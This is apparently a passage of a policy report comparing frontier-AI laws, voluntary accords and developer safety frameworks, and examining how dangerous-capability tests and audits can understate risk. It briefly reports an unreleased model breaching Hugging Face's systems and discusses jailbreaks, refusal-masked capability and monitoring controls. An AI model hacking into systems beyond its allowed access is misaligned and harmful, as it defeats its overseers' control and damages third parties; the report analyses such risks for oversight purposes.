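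The audit can't be more demanding than the framework. If a company promised only to "consider" delaying a model that crosses its cyber threshold, and its managers rejected a delay after discussing it for ten minutes, the auditor would have to report that the company had kept its promise. The Act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices", but those standards were developed for company accounts and don't cover how to test a safeguard against misuse.

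Developers may also be cautious about what they write down. Cooley, a law firm, warns clients that an audit report could become a "roadmap" for regulators and evidence in litigation, and suggests reviewing the role of legal privilege in the audit. Before starting, an auditor should settle whether the company will withhold any relevant records by claiming privilege.

Illinois also lets a developer follow a federal regime instead, if the state agency designates one as equivalent. The federal regime would have to include comparable incident reporting and independent audits.

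### The White House accord

The Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities, signed on 29 September 2026, also provides for outside scrutiny, and on a faster timetable. Its six signatories include Meta, which refused the EU Code, but not Amazon or Microsoft, which signed it. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) gives the wording of the four commitments. Each company will:

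- run internal controls that monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and that keep the models from hacking into systems in unintended ways;
- empower an internal team to make sure the controls work and that somebody fixes any problems;
- partner with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess whether the controls are operating as intended;
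- appoint an independent committee of its board to oversee this work and receive the reports.

This structure is sensible, and banks have long used something like it. But each company decides what its controls should achieve, so an auditor could find them "operating as intended" even if the company set very low goals. The wording also lets a company choose an evaluator instead of an auditor, and the evaluator might only test the model.

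Companies face no penalty for breaching the accord. Duball found that the White House had announced no enforcement mechanism. *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) reported that House Speaker Mike Johnson called the document "a statement of principles". President Trump expects the companies to police one another because their businesses are at stake if something goes wrong. That could work for failures that make headlines, but a company is unlikely to notice a weak control inside a rival and may have weak controls of its own.

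The September text contained no dates. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*, lists those that the companies and the government's task force agreed on in early December. By 31 December 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and will "aim to" hold a meeting of the board committee. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

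These deadlines give an outsider something to check within weeks, but only the roadmap is necessarily public. A company could hire an auditor without disclosing the firm's name, the scope of its work or the criteria. An outsider should ask for all three in January, since a company that has hired an auditor will have them in the contract.

Commentators who favour self-regulation have given the accord a qualified welcome. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, calls it "in many ways a positive step" that leaves other questions of governance open. In *I audit tech companies for a living* (Federal News Network, 2026), a commercial auditor wants rules for the auditors themselves, arguing partly that without them, firms that do the work properly will lose clients to firms that don't.

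### Federal bills and rules in Asia

Congress has not enacted a law on frontier AI, and Duball reported in September that President Trump still opposed one. An executive order of June 2026 created only a voluntary government review of new models. Transformer, an AI policy publication, compared the three main proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). All three would create a regulator within the Department of Commerce that could stop a dangerous model, and would let stricter state laws stand. They differ in how far they would replace the developer's judgement with the government's. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act contains no binding safety standards, while Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require developers to get approval before a release. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies, which is closer to permanent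 inspection than to a yearly audit. A separate bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligent AI outright.

China already uses numerical limits. Providers of many public chatbots must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities. A 2024 technical document, now the basis of a national standard, requires a model to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should refuse and no more than 5 per cent of those it should answer. An inspector can check this quite easily. However, much of the forbidden content is political, so a good score may measure censorship more than safeguards against weapons or fraud.

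South Korea's AI Basic Act, which took effect on 22 January 2026, is closer to the American state laws. Developers of models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the model's life, and submit the results to the science ministry. The government said it would hold off on fines for at least the first year.

The table compares the instruments that matter most for the large Western developers.

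| Instrument | Who is covered | What they must write or publish | Deadline for reporting serious incidents | Must an outsider check? | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, with the Code's Safety and Security chapter | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ operations; the Code binds signatories | Framework and model reports to the AI Office; public summaries where necessary | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | External evaluators test models, with two exceptions; no compliance audit | Duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 |
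| California SB 53 | Frontier developers (above 10²⁶ operations); most duties only above $500 million revenue | Public framework and transparency reports | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | No | January 2027 |
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | As in California | As in California, plus registration and a redacted audit report | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | Yes, a yearly independent audit | January 2027; framework and audit January 2028 |
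| White House accord | Six signatories | Roadmap for technical controls | None | Yes, an external auditor or evaluator, but only as a promise | Hiring by 31 December 2026 |

### The everyday misuse these rules leave out

These laws and pledges will not help most people who suffer from the misuse of AI. Suppose fraudsters use cloned voices to steal $5,000 from each of 300,000 people. The total is $1.5 billion, but no single incident comes near the $1 billion threshold. Under the three state laws, the developer whose model cloned the voices need not assess that risk, mention it in a transparency report or notify anyone. The same is true of blackmail, fake intimate images, harassment, ordinary influence campaigns and the routine cyberattacks that criminals carry out with a model's help. The White House accord names cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but none of its four commitments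 mentions fraud or sexual images.

Developers address these harms in their usage policies. On these policies, the state laws require only that the transparency report list general restrictions on use. A developer must therefore state that it forbids scams, but it doesn't have to disclose how often its model helps with one. The ban on false statements covers only statements about catastrophic risk and the framework, so if a company exaggerated how well it blocks sexual deepfakes, a regulator would have to use general consumer-protection law.

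The EU's rules go a little further. Harmful manipulation is one of four risks that the Code requires signatories to address, and they must judge for themselves whether other harms to society or to fundamental rights are large enough to count as systemic. The AI Act also requires providers to mark synthetic content so that software can detect it. During negotiations over the amendments, the Council and the Parliament supported a ban on AI that makes sexual images of people without their consent.

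Other laws apply to the people and websites that spread harmful content. The US TAKE IT DOWN Act of 2025, for example, requires platforms to remove nonconsensual intimate images within 48 hours of a valid request. It may well help victims more than any safety framework would. But it doesn't require developers to measure or report how often their models produce such images, so an outsider who wants to know has to test the model or ask the developer.

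### Flexible rules and fixed ones

Legislators deliberately left this much to developers. Singer and colleagues write that they faced a dilemma, because regulating too early may entrench measures that don't work, while waiting too long may leave the public exposed. SB 53 is meant to ease this dilemma by producing evidence. Companies have most of the technical expertise, so they design the safeguards and disclose their reasons, and public bodies verify the claims. On this view, even a mediocre framework is useful because the next legislature can use it to learn what to require.

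China's refusal quota gives this argument some support. The quota was written for chatbots in 2024 and is a poor standard for agents that can find software flaws on their own. If California had set a fixed test of its own in 2025, that test might already be out of date.

The objection is that developers write the rules by which the state will judge them. A law that punishes broken promises can also discourage precise ones, because a company that commits itself to a numerical limit can be fined for exceeding it, while a competitor that promises "appropriate" safeguards runs almost no such risk. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, whom Duball quotes, wants legal liability and regulation instead, arguing that developers are racing each other while the public bears the consequences.

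Verification is also currently the weaker part of "trust but verify". California's Office of Emergency Services receives reports, but SB 53 gives it no auditor to inspect developers. Singer and colleagues, who broadly support the law, accept that the state needs stronger evaluation arrangements and must ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

The case for flexibility is much less persuasive about how precisely developers state their limits than about where they set them. Nobody knows today what the right biological threshold will be in 2028, but a state could let each developer choose its own threshold and still require it to be precise enough to audit. None of the three state laws expressly requires this. Singer and colleagues list how detailed a framework should be among the questions still open in California, and New York's new office may also have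 to answer it.

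## Reading a developer's own safety framework

Companies decide most of what their safety frameworks contain, so anyone checking a framework has to work out what it commits the company to do. This takes some care, because companies often use almost the same words for rules they must follow and goals they only hope to reach.

### The parts of a framework

A full framework has five parts. Risk domains are the kinds of harm the company watches for, such as biological weapons. Each domain has a capability threshold, which is the level of dangerous ability at which the company has to act, and required safeguards, which are the measures it must then have in place. Decision rights determine who judges whether a model has crossed a threshold and who may release it. Revision rules determine how the company may change the framework.

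OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) links a capability threshold to required safeguards and a process for deciding on release. A model reaches the "High" biological threshold if it gives novices meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI may not release such a model without safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. An internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership decides, and a board committee oversees the decision.

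The threshold and the safeguard form an if-then pair, and an auditor needs to be able to measure both. To take invented figures, if novices using the model complete more than 30 per cent of a set of weapons-related tasks, the filters might have to stop at least 99 per cent of attempts to get such help. Stelling and colleagues also want the company to explain why that level of protection keeps the remaining risk within its tolerance, because otherwise the two numbers may be unrelated.

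A reader should check how a framework defines harm before reading its thresholds. OpenAI and Anthropic both put the definition in a footnote. OpenAI counts harm as severe only if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or causes hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. An attack that killed 500 people would far exceed California's cutoff of 50 deaths or serious injuries but still fall below OpenAI's. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) defines catastrophic risk as the most severe potential harms, such as threats to human existence or the destabilisation of global systems.

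### Rules, goals and options

The word "will" in a safety framework doesn't reliably show what a company has bound itself to do. Anthropic says it will publish a Risk Report, its assessment of the dangers of its models, every three to six months, and outsiders can check the publication dates. It also says it "will work toward a practice of seeking" outside review of those reports, but a few exploratory meetings might satisfy that clause. According to a footnote, the table column of planned safeguards only summarises commitments made elsewhere, although it looks like a list of promises.

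Anthropic also keeps a public roadmap of safety goals, which it describes as "not hard commitments". In February 2026 it set a goal of finding jailbreaks, prompts that get round a model's safeguards, at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. The deadline was 1 January 2027. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records the goal as complete on 6 October 2026, after a comparison with bounties run between April and September. Few binding clauses have such a clear deadline and measure of success. But Anthropic ran the comparison and judged the result itself, and missing the target would not have broken any rule.

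Readers can check how much a clause requires by asking what the company could do, or leave undone, without breaching it. For example, OpenAI commits to having third parties test a model's dangerous capabilities only if it deems that the release warrants deeper testing, and only "when available and feasible". It could therefore release a model with no outside testing and still comply.

### Five companies' frameworks compared

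Anthropic's current policy, version 3.4, took effect on 8 July 2026, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as current on 2 December. OpenAI's version 2 dates from April 2025. In August 2026, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that the company was replacing it after an unreleased OpenAI model breached the systems of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. The details below on Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI come mainly from the frameworks that Stelling and colleagues assessed before February 2026, so a checker should look for later versions.

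Anthropic and OpenAI each have two thresholds for biological weapons, a lower one for help to novices and a higher one for new weapons. Anthropic's lower threshold applies when a model significantly helps people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage. Its higher threshold applies when a model could replace one of the few hundred leading specialists a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit to develop a weapon as destructive as COVID-19. OpenAI's higher threshold, "Critical", covers a model that lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or that can complete the whole engineering cycle without human intervention.

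Both companies fix the date of at least one baseline. OpenAI measures help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and Anthropic measures help with new weapons against the best AI models of 2023. A fixed date keeps a series of small increases from going unnoticed, which could happen under the NIST draft.

The two companies differ most on cyberattacks. OpenAI has a High threshold for models that automate attacks on reasonably well-defended targets and a Critical one for models that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without human help. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for cyber misuse. Williams and Freund, two researchers at the think tank GovAI, write in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that version 3.0 of the policy removed nuclear and radiological risks and the references to cyber operations without explaining why. Anyone checking how Anthropic handles cyber misuse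 has to look in its other documents.

Google DeepMind covered the widest range and was the only company to include all four domains that the SaferAI researchers suggest: weapons, offensive cyber operations, harmful manipulation and automated AI research. Meta starts from catastrophic outcomes and works back to the ways a model could contribute to them. One such outcome is an automated attack that takes over a company-sized network with up-to-date software and strong login checks. xAI also publishes threat scenarios, but its final framework of August 2025 left out the specific capability thresholds from its draft.

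Executives make the final decision at Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, approve each Risk Report and decide on any release plans that depend on it. If they justify going ahead largely by the risks that other companies' models already pose, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve the report. OpenAI's leadership can reject its Safety Advisory Group's advice. The frameworks of xAI, Meta and Google DeepMind seem to give an outsider less information. They scored 16, 15 and 11 per cent on governance, a measure that covers decision-making, audit, board oversight and transparency.

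Anthropic goes further than OpenAI on outside review. About once a year, it commissions a third party to check whether it followed the policy's main procedures, though not whether the results were good. The Trust can also request an external review of a Risk Report. Otherwise, Anthropic must get a full external review only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version is "significantly redacted".

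Both conditions depend heavily on Anthropic's own judgement. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automating AI research. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that in November 2026 Anthropic declared this threshold met because of what it expected from future models. Yet the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, said that this model had not met it. Anthropic could argue that no highly capable model exists yet and no review is due. A critic could reply that the threshold explicitly includes expected progress. An outsider should ask Anthropic which reading it uses.

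Some large developers have published no framework. When the SaferAI researchers did their assessment, 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI had promised one at the Seoul summit but not published it. Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither promised nor published one. Mistral has signed the EU Code, so it must give the AI Office a framework, though the public may see a summary at most.

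### What the SaferAI study measured

Stelling and colleagues scored twelve frameworks against 65 weighted criteria. They took the criteria from an earlier proposal that adapts risk management from industries such as aviation and nuclear power to AI. The criteria fall into four dimensions, shown in the table below, which count equally towards the total. One researcher scored governance, another scored the other three dimensions, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. Each criterion could receive 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 per cent, and a commitment worded "we may consider" scored lower than one worded "we will".

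| Company | Overall | Governance | Treating risks | Identifying risks | Analysing and evaluating risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 26% | 21% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 32% | 28% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 17% | 18% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 23% | 27% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 11% | 27% | 22% | 21% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 24% | 28% | 7% | 13% |
| Amazon | 18% | 22% | 23% | 11% | 16% |
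| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 22% | 21% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 14% | 11% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 12% | 14% |
| Naver | 10% | 17% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 7% | 5% |
| Median | 18% | 20% | 21% | 16% | 17% |
| Peer ceiling | 51% | 75% | 54% | 47% | 28% |

The peer ceiling is the score a company would get if it matched the best practice among the twelve on every criterion. It is 51 per cent, almost three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could improve a great deal by copying each other. In analysing and evaluating risks, the ceiling is only 28 per cent, and OpenAI has already reached it. Scoring higher there needs methods that no company had yet put in its framework.

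Risk tolerance is part of that weakest dimension. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would accept. Most used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without giving a measurable condition. No company published estimates of how likely or how severe its risk scenarios were. An auditor will therefore usually have no usable company limit against which to check the remaining risk.

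The frameworks are also weak on new dangers and internal checks. No company scored above 10 per cent for having a process to find kinds of risk it hadn't already listed. Seven of the twelve scored zero on internal audit, and only Anthropic described a position similar to a chief risk officer. Stelling and colleagues conclude that the frameworks may be more useful for helping companies improve their own risk management than for holding them to account. This is partly because the discretionary wording limits what a regulator can verify, and partly because nobody can assess in advance the safeguards that companies promise to "develop" later.

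The study's main limitation is that it scores text rather than conduct. A careful company that writes little gets a low score, and a careless company can get a high one by making detailed promises that it later breaks. Companies also get credit for setting a threshold, even one that is far too high. The researchers accept that scorers can reasonably disagree, and they disclose that SaferAI helped write G42's framework, which came third. Rankings can also change with the evidence used. Meta came just ahead of Google DeepMind here, but AI Lab Watch, which also assesses conduct and research, gave Google DeepMind 20 per cent and Meta 5.

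SaferAI's 2024 ratings aren't comparable with the present study's because they drew on system cards and research papers as well as frameworks. An earlier version of the study also gave slightly different totals, probably because the researchers rescored companies that updated their frameworks during the work and rechecked the others for consistency. Anthropic's score of 34 per cent is for version 2.2 of its policy, not the version now in force.

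### Scoring one clause

One of the study's criteria is whether a company has defined its risk tolerance, at least in words, for every risk domain. The example below applies this criterion to OpenAI's rule that a model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize the associated risk of severe harm" before release. The score is illustrative and isn't from the study.

1. Find the tolerance. The criterion asks for the most risk the company will accept, and this rule is the closest OpenAI comes to stating it.
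2. Check the severity. OpenAI defines severe harm with figures for deaths and economic damage, so this part is explicit.
3. Check how much risk of that harm is acceptable. OpenAI gives no probability and describes no scenario that it would refuse to risk. "Sufficiently" leaves the matter to its advisers and leadership.
4. Check the coverage. The same rule applies to biology, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. The criterion allows one tolerance for all domains, so OpenAI loses nothing here.
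5. Choose the score. OpenAI has defined the harm but hardly touched on how much risk of it to accept, so 10 per cent, for a criterion "barely acknowledged", seems fair.

Another scorer could defend a score of 25 per cent because the figures for severity are concrete. If all 65 criteria had equal weight, that choice would change OpenAI's total by about a quarter of a percentage point (15 ÷ 65). A single disputed score hardly matters, but a consistently strict scorer could lower a company's total by several points. The study's appendix gives a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores, so a reader who disagrees can check them.

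OpenAI could make the clause checkable by adding a sentence that sets a numerical limit. For example, it could commit not to release a model if it estimates more than a 1 in 10,000 chance per year that the model will contribute to an attack killing 1,000 people. Experts would argue about the estimate, but an auditor could check whether OpenAI had made one and kept to its limit.

### How pause commitments have changed

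Developers can revise their own safety frameworks, so a framework's commitments are only as reliable as the developer's willingness to keep them. Anthropic published its first framework in September 2023 and presented it as a commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risk acceptable. Many readers took this to mean the company would pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Version 3.0, dated 24 February 2026, dropped that language.

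Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. It argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one company stops while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections determine the pace of development and the company that stopped can do less safety research. Anthropic therefore turned some of its commitments into recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot follow alone. These include security strong enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model. Anthropic kept its existing protections meant to stop its models from helping with chemical and biological weapons, and added the Risk Reports and the roadmap.

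Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They already doubted that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an honest account of its constraints to a promise it wouldn't keep. They also value the Risk Reports because these cover some models used only inside the company and explain why Anthropic decided to proceed. Their main worry is that Anthropic is now more likely to release models that pose unacceptable risks. They think a public pause would also have warned the world that the danger was serious, and that a report in which Anthropic acknowledges high risk but defends a release will not have the same effect. They also fear other companies will weaken their promises without adding any new transparency.

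The old promise was looser than many people thought. Under version 2.2 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" until they were. The new policy still allows a pause. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that the company suspended the general release of new frontier models on 30 November 2026. But Anthropic appears to have done this by choice, so outsiders could not have predicted the pause from the policy and can't use the policy to judge when it should end.

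OpenAI must still "halt further development" if a model reaches a Critical threshold, until it has specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. The trigger is clear, but the condition for resuming is vague because OpenAI writes that standard itself. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum critique, objected that the company had not yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI wrote in the framework that it expected to update the document before any model reached that level.

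OpenAI's Astra model tested this rule. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities and would slow the model's development, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). By 18 August it had paused two weeks of training and put its largest planned training run of that type on hold, but it was still rewriting the framework. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed the Critical rating on 1 September. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that the company was by then preparing a broad release that would restrict the model's strongest cyber tools. To judge whether OpenAI kept its rule, an auditor would need dated records showing when it specified the Critical safeguards and what training continued until then.

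Smaller revisions matter too. Anthropic (2026) lists several ways it fell short of its first policy, including finishing a round of tests three days after a three-month deadline. The next version extended the interval to six months so that staff wouldn't have to rush. That may have been sensible, but outsiders could assess the change only because the original policy set a specific deadline. Anthropic publishes marked-up comparisons for its smaller revisions of 2026, but its version list shows none for the complete rewrite in February. A checker should keep dated copies and compare them clause by clause.

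### Safeguards that depend on competitors

OpenAI reserves the right to relax its safeguards if another company releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change won't meaningfully increase overall risk, acknowledge the change publicly, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's.

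The reasoning is that strict filters achieve little if an attacker can use a rival's model instead. But suppose OpenAI's filters stop 99 per cent of harmful biology requests and the rival's stop 70. OpenAI could weaken its filters to just above 70 per cent and still be more protective than the rival. Only its own assessment of the overall risk would prevent this. If several companies had the same clause, the least careful developer could lower the standard for all of them. Stelling and colleagues warn of this kind of collective weakening. The duty to acknowledge a change does help a checker, because OpenAI's original standard should still apply unless it has announced one.

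Anthropic's policy has contained such a clause from the start. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened it to cover any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Under version 3, Anthropic instead starts from a lower level of protection and promises more if its competitors do well or fall far behind.

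Two of these promises include a delay, and both are hard to trigger. If Anthropic has "clear evidence" that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will hold back its own until it can make a strong safety case. If it has strong evidence that all its competitors can make such a case, it will delay to match their safeguards. A single careless or secretive competitor therefore releases Anthropic from the second promise. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition is met. Under a third, more practical promise, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match a competitor's safeguard if it is clearly better and Anthropic could match it at similar cost, though it won't necessarily delay a release.

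### A second framework for the law

Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework in December 2025, shortly before SB 53 took effect. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article from the watchdog group The Midas Project, Gallagher calls the framework significantly thinner than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says its risk tiers have no binding safeguards attached. Stelling and colleagues also found the Responsible Scaling Policy more comprehensive, so they scored that document. Anthropic says it wants to keep the voluntary policy focused on its most important measures and deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

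OpenAI adopted a similar arrangement in May 2026. OpenAI (2026) describes the *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach, while the *Frontier Governance Framework* is its official framework under California law and the public summary of its framework under the EU Code. The legal document is broader in some ways. It covers harmful manipulation, uses California's figures of 50 deaths or $1 billion, and commits OpenAI not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels. Its top tier for cyberattacks has nearly the same wording as the Critical threshold in the voluntary *Preparedness Framework*, but it omits the duty to halt development, and OpenAI "may" seek input from outside experts.

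California can fine a developer for violating its framework, and each company has designated a legal document as that framework. If OpenAI ignored its promise to halt development, which is in a separate document, a regulator would first have to show that the promise was legally part of the framework. OpenAI says the two documents together describe its practices, which might help the regulator's case. The state's ban on misleading claims about catastrophic risk should apply to both documents.

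Companies have a fair argument for this separation, because the threat of a fine discourages ambitious promises. But the detailed commitments may then be in a document that nobody can enforce, and an audit of the legal document could be easy to pass. Gallagher expects an auditor would probably find Anthropic in compliance, because the legal document requires so little. The client should decide which of the two documents supplies the criteria before commissioning an audit.

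### Do strict thresholds encourage denial?

Anthropic's other defence of version 3 is that forcing a company to stop work when its model crosses a threshold discourages honesty. The company's staff then have a strong reason to conclude that the model hasn't crossed it. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, describing "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't think that Anthropic gave in to this pressure.

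Anthropic's record gives some support to the idea that companies are more candid when crossing a threshold has softer consequences. On 10 February 2026, under the old policy, it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later, the new policy removed that threshold. In November, Anthropic declared that the new policy's more demanding threshold had been met, which did not trigger an automatic pause. But its models had also improved a great deal in those nine months, so the change of policy may have had little to do with the declaration.

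Astra is evidence on the other side, because OpenAI declared the threshold crossed even though its rule carried about the harshest consequence a framework can contain. But the breach at Hugging Face had already drawn attention to what OpenAI's models could do, so a denial would have been hard to sustain. Anthropic also activated its stronger biological safeguards in 2025, when strict thresholds were still in force, though by then the safeguards were ready and it didn't have to stop anything. Developers are probably under the most pressure to deny crossing a threshold when the required safeguards don't exist and the only alternative is a long delay.

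The argument is therefore a good reason not to let a company be the only judge of whether its model has crossed a threshold that requires a pause. It is a weaker reason to remove the pause, because a framework could keep it and give the decision to an outside body that gains nothing from the release. Anthropic recommends something close to this for the industry, with third parties deciding whether each developer's safety argument is adequate, but its own policy leaves that decision with its chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer.

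## Checking the tests of dangerous capabilities and safeguards

Whoever decides whether a model has crossed a threshold, a chief executive or an outside body, has to rely on tests. Capability tests measure how much the model could help an attacker if it had no safeguards, and safeguard tests measure how well the developer's safeguards work. A developer can justify releasing a dangerous model only if the safeguards are good enough for the danger, so an auditor has to check both kinds of test.

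OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is an example of this evidence. OpenAI published it on 3 September, when it released Astra, and rated the model Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological and chemical weapons. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, received the same ratings in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

### From a threat model to a test

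A threat model describes who might attack, what they would need and where they would get stuck. For its High biological threshold, OpenAI imagines a novice who wants to produce a known pathogen. It thinks novices would get stuck mainly in the laboratory, because they lack the practical knowledge that scientists gain from doing experiments. It therefore tests whether the AI model can work out why a laboratory procedure has failed, and compares the model's scores with experts' scores. For the Critical threshold, OpenAI imagines an expert who wants to design a new pathogen, so it tests whether the model can predict the results of unpublished experiments on proteins and viruses.

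Every step in this reasoning is a judgement, and OpenAI presents its choice of bottlenecks as a hypothesis. A high score on laboratory questions overstates the danger if novices mostly fail because they can't buy the materials, while a low score understates it if they mostly need help with planning. An auditor should ask what evidence supports the choice of bottlenecks and whether independent experts agreed with it.

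OpenAI keeps its detailed biological scenarios secret because they could help attackers, though it has shown them to selected third parties. The secrecy is sensible, but it prevents outsiders from checking whether the tests cover the scenarios. An auditor with access could check each scenario for steps that no test covers.

The same check matters for cyberattacks. OpenAI's scenarios include an attack that spreads by itself through widely used software, the disruption of critical infrastructure, and a break-in at international financial institutions that costs billions of dollars. The company assesses the risk of whole campaigns because a user can combine harmless-looking steps from several sessions or accounts. But most of its automated tests measure whether the model can find or exploit individual flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) acknowledges that such tests leave out much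 of what makes an attack succeed on a large scale, including deception and adapting to defenders.

### Question sets, agent tasks and uplift trials

Question sets are the cheapest tests. They are easy to repeat, and their results are easy to compare with human scores, but they measure only what a model knows, and an attacker also has to apply that knowledge. The table shows the four sets that OpenAI used for the High biological threshold. In the last column, Astra's refusals and its safe, limited answers count as correct.

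| Question set | Questions | Threshold | Astra's score | Score with refusals counted as correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 31% | 55.8% | 63.1% |
| Errors in published protocols | 108 | 54% | 41.4% | 45.4% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 80% | 63.3% | 90.0% |
| Errors in unpublished protocols | 156 | 36.4% | 48.4% | 63.5% |

In an agent task, the model works through many steps with software tools. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, gave Astra scientific papers and asked it to rebuild the biological AI models they described. A version trained not to refuse reached 83 per cent of the published performance, compared with 69 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Developers' tests are also moving closer to laboratory work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes a test of how much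 of a simulated laboratory workflow the newer Astra could carry out alone, using harmless organisms. Agent tasks resemble real misuse more than questions do, but they leave out the human attacker.

An uplift trial measures how much a model helps people complete a safe stand-in for a dangerous task. Researchers randomly divide people with similar training into two groups. One group gets the model, and the other gets only ordinary tools such as a search engine. The researchers then compare how many people in each group complete the task. The difference is a direct estimate of marginal risk, the risk the model adds beyond that of ordinary tools.

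Such trials need a lot of people. In the earlier example, 10 per cent of novices succeed with a search engine and 14 per cent with the model. Researchers would need just over 1,000 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level. With 50 in each, they would probably find no significant difference, and a developer could wrongly present this as evidence that the model adds no risk. An auditor should always ask how small a difference the trial could have detected.

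Trials are also slow. OpenAI replaced Astra after eleven weeks, less time than a serious laboratory study would probably take. For its biological rating, OpenAI used earlier laboratory trials alongside the question sets, and it accepts that further trials might change the rating. The U.S. AI Safety Institute adds that imitating attackers realistically can itself be dangerous or unethical. Even a good trial therefore measures success at a substitute task, and someone has to judge how much the result shows about the real one.

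### How weak testing understates risk

Testers can easily miss some of a model's abilities. They may give it too little time or the wrong tools, or the model may refuse to answer. Drawing out a model's full ability is called elicitation. OpenAI describes its test results as a lower bound because better elicitation could reveal more.

OpenAI's browser test shows that a result can depend on how long the test runs. OpenAI's experts told Astra to find and exploit unknown flaws in a widely used browser, without advising it how. Astra first succeeded after 29 hours, so the testers would have recorded a failure if they had stopped after a day. They then found that their copy of the browser lacked some of the official release's protections, so they had Astra try again on that release, which took another 12 hours.

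UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, studied this problem more generally in mid-2026. Standard evaluations limit how much computing power an agent may use. The institute found that raising this limit changes how capable a model appears, how hard a task it can solve, and how fast the whole field seems to be advancing. Developers often write in published evaluations that a model cannot do a task, when they have usually shown only that it couldn't do it within a particular compute limit. An auditor should ask for results at several compute limits. If the score was still rising at the highest one, the developer has not found the most the model can do.

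Refusals can also hide ability. On the 60 tacit-knowledge questions, Astra's unadjusted score was equivalent to 38 correct answers, well below the threshold of 48 (80 per cent). But it had declined or only partly answered about 16 questions. It scores 90 per cent if these count as correct, as in OpenAI's adjusted figures, and about 86 per cent (38 ÷ 44) if they are left out. Without an adjustment, its developer's safety training would have kept it below the threshold despite its ability.

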